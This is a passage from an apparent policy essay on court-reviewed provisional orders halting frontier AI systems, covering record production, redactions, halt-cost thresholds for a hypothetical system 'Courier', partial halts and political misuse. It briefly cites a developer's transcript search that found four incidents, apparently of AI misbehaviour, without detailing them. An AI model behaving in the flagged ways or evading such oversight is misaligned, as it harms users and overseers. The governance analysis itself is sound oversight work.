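A developer could wait for the provisional order to expire before handing over its records. To prevent this, the order's time limit should pause while records the agency has requested are overdue. If the developer refuses to produce them, the judge should be free to assume that they would have supported the agency's case.

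That assumption would be unfair to a developer that made an honest mistake. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of its four incidents. While gathering files for METR, it noticed that its search had missed some transcripts, and it then found the fourth. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. A developer should have to swear to what it searched and how, and the judge should penalise only concealment or carelessness.

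Confidentiality is a separate problem, as the redactions in METR's November assessment of Anthropic showed. The judge and both sides' experts should see everything. The public version of an order should at least describe what was removed, as the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill, would require when officials redact a final order.

### A system too costly to halt

Suppose Courier becomes so widely used that a 30-day halt costs $60 billion. If a missed danger would still cost $600 billion, the threshold rises from 1 to 10 percent, and the flag that easily justified a halt before no longer does. If that loss grows as fast as the cost of the halt, the threshold stays the same. But the loss from some catastrophes, such as a biological attack aided by the system, doesn't depend much on how many ordinary customers the system has.

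A partial halt can let the official act on weaker evidence. Assume that blocking only Courier's unsupervised payments and file changes costs $0.6 billion and prevents nine-tenths of the loss. In the original $60 billion version, the threshold is then 0.6/54, or about 1 percent, and the official can act on the first flag. The FRONTIER Act would allow orders limited to particular users, purposes or channels of access. The draft should also require developers of widely used systems to build in the ability to impose such limits in advance, and to keep a basic service running for hospitals and other essential users.

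Developers may still benefit from becoming indispensable, and the draft can't remove that advantage.

### Political misuse

The official who estimates the loss largely controls the result. Courier is suspended if the estimated loss is $600 billion but not if it is $60 billion. An official could choose the higher figure out of dislike for the developer, or the lower one to win a favour from it. The agency should publish its method for estimating losses before any case arises, and apply the same tests to every comparable system.

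The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to send each order to Congress within three days, but to publish only final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order. A provisional order could therefore harm a company for weeks without any published reasons. Under the draft, the agency should publish its reasons when it issues the provisional order, leaving out only details that would help an attacker. Ten days is short enough to limit the damage before a judge sees the evidence.

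The agency can also misuse its power by doing nothing. If it suspends one flagged system and spares another, no judge will review the second decision, because there is no order to challenge. The agency should have to record its reasons each time it leaves a flagged system in use and send them to an inspector general, who could compare how it treated each company.
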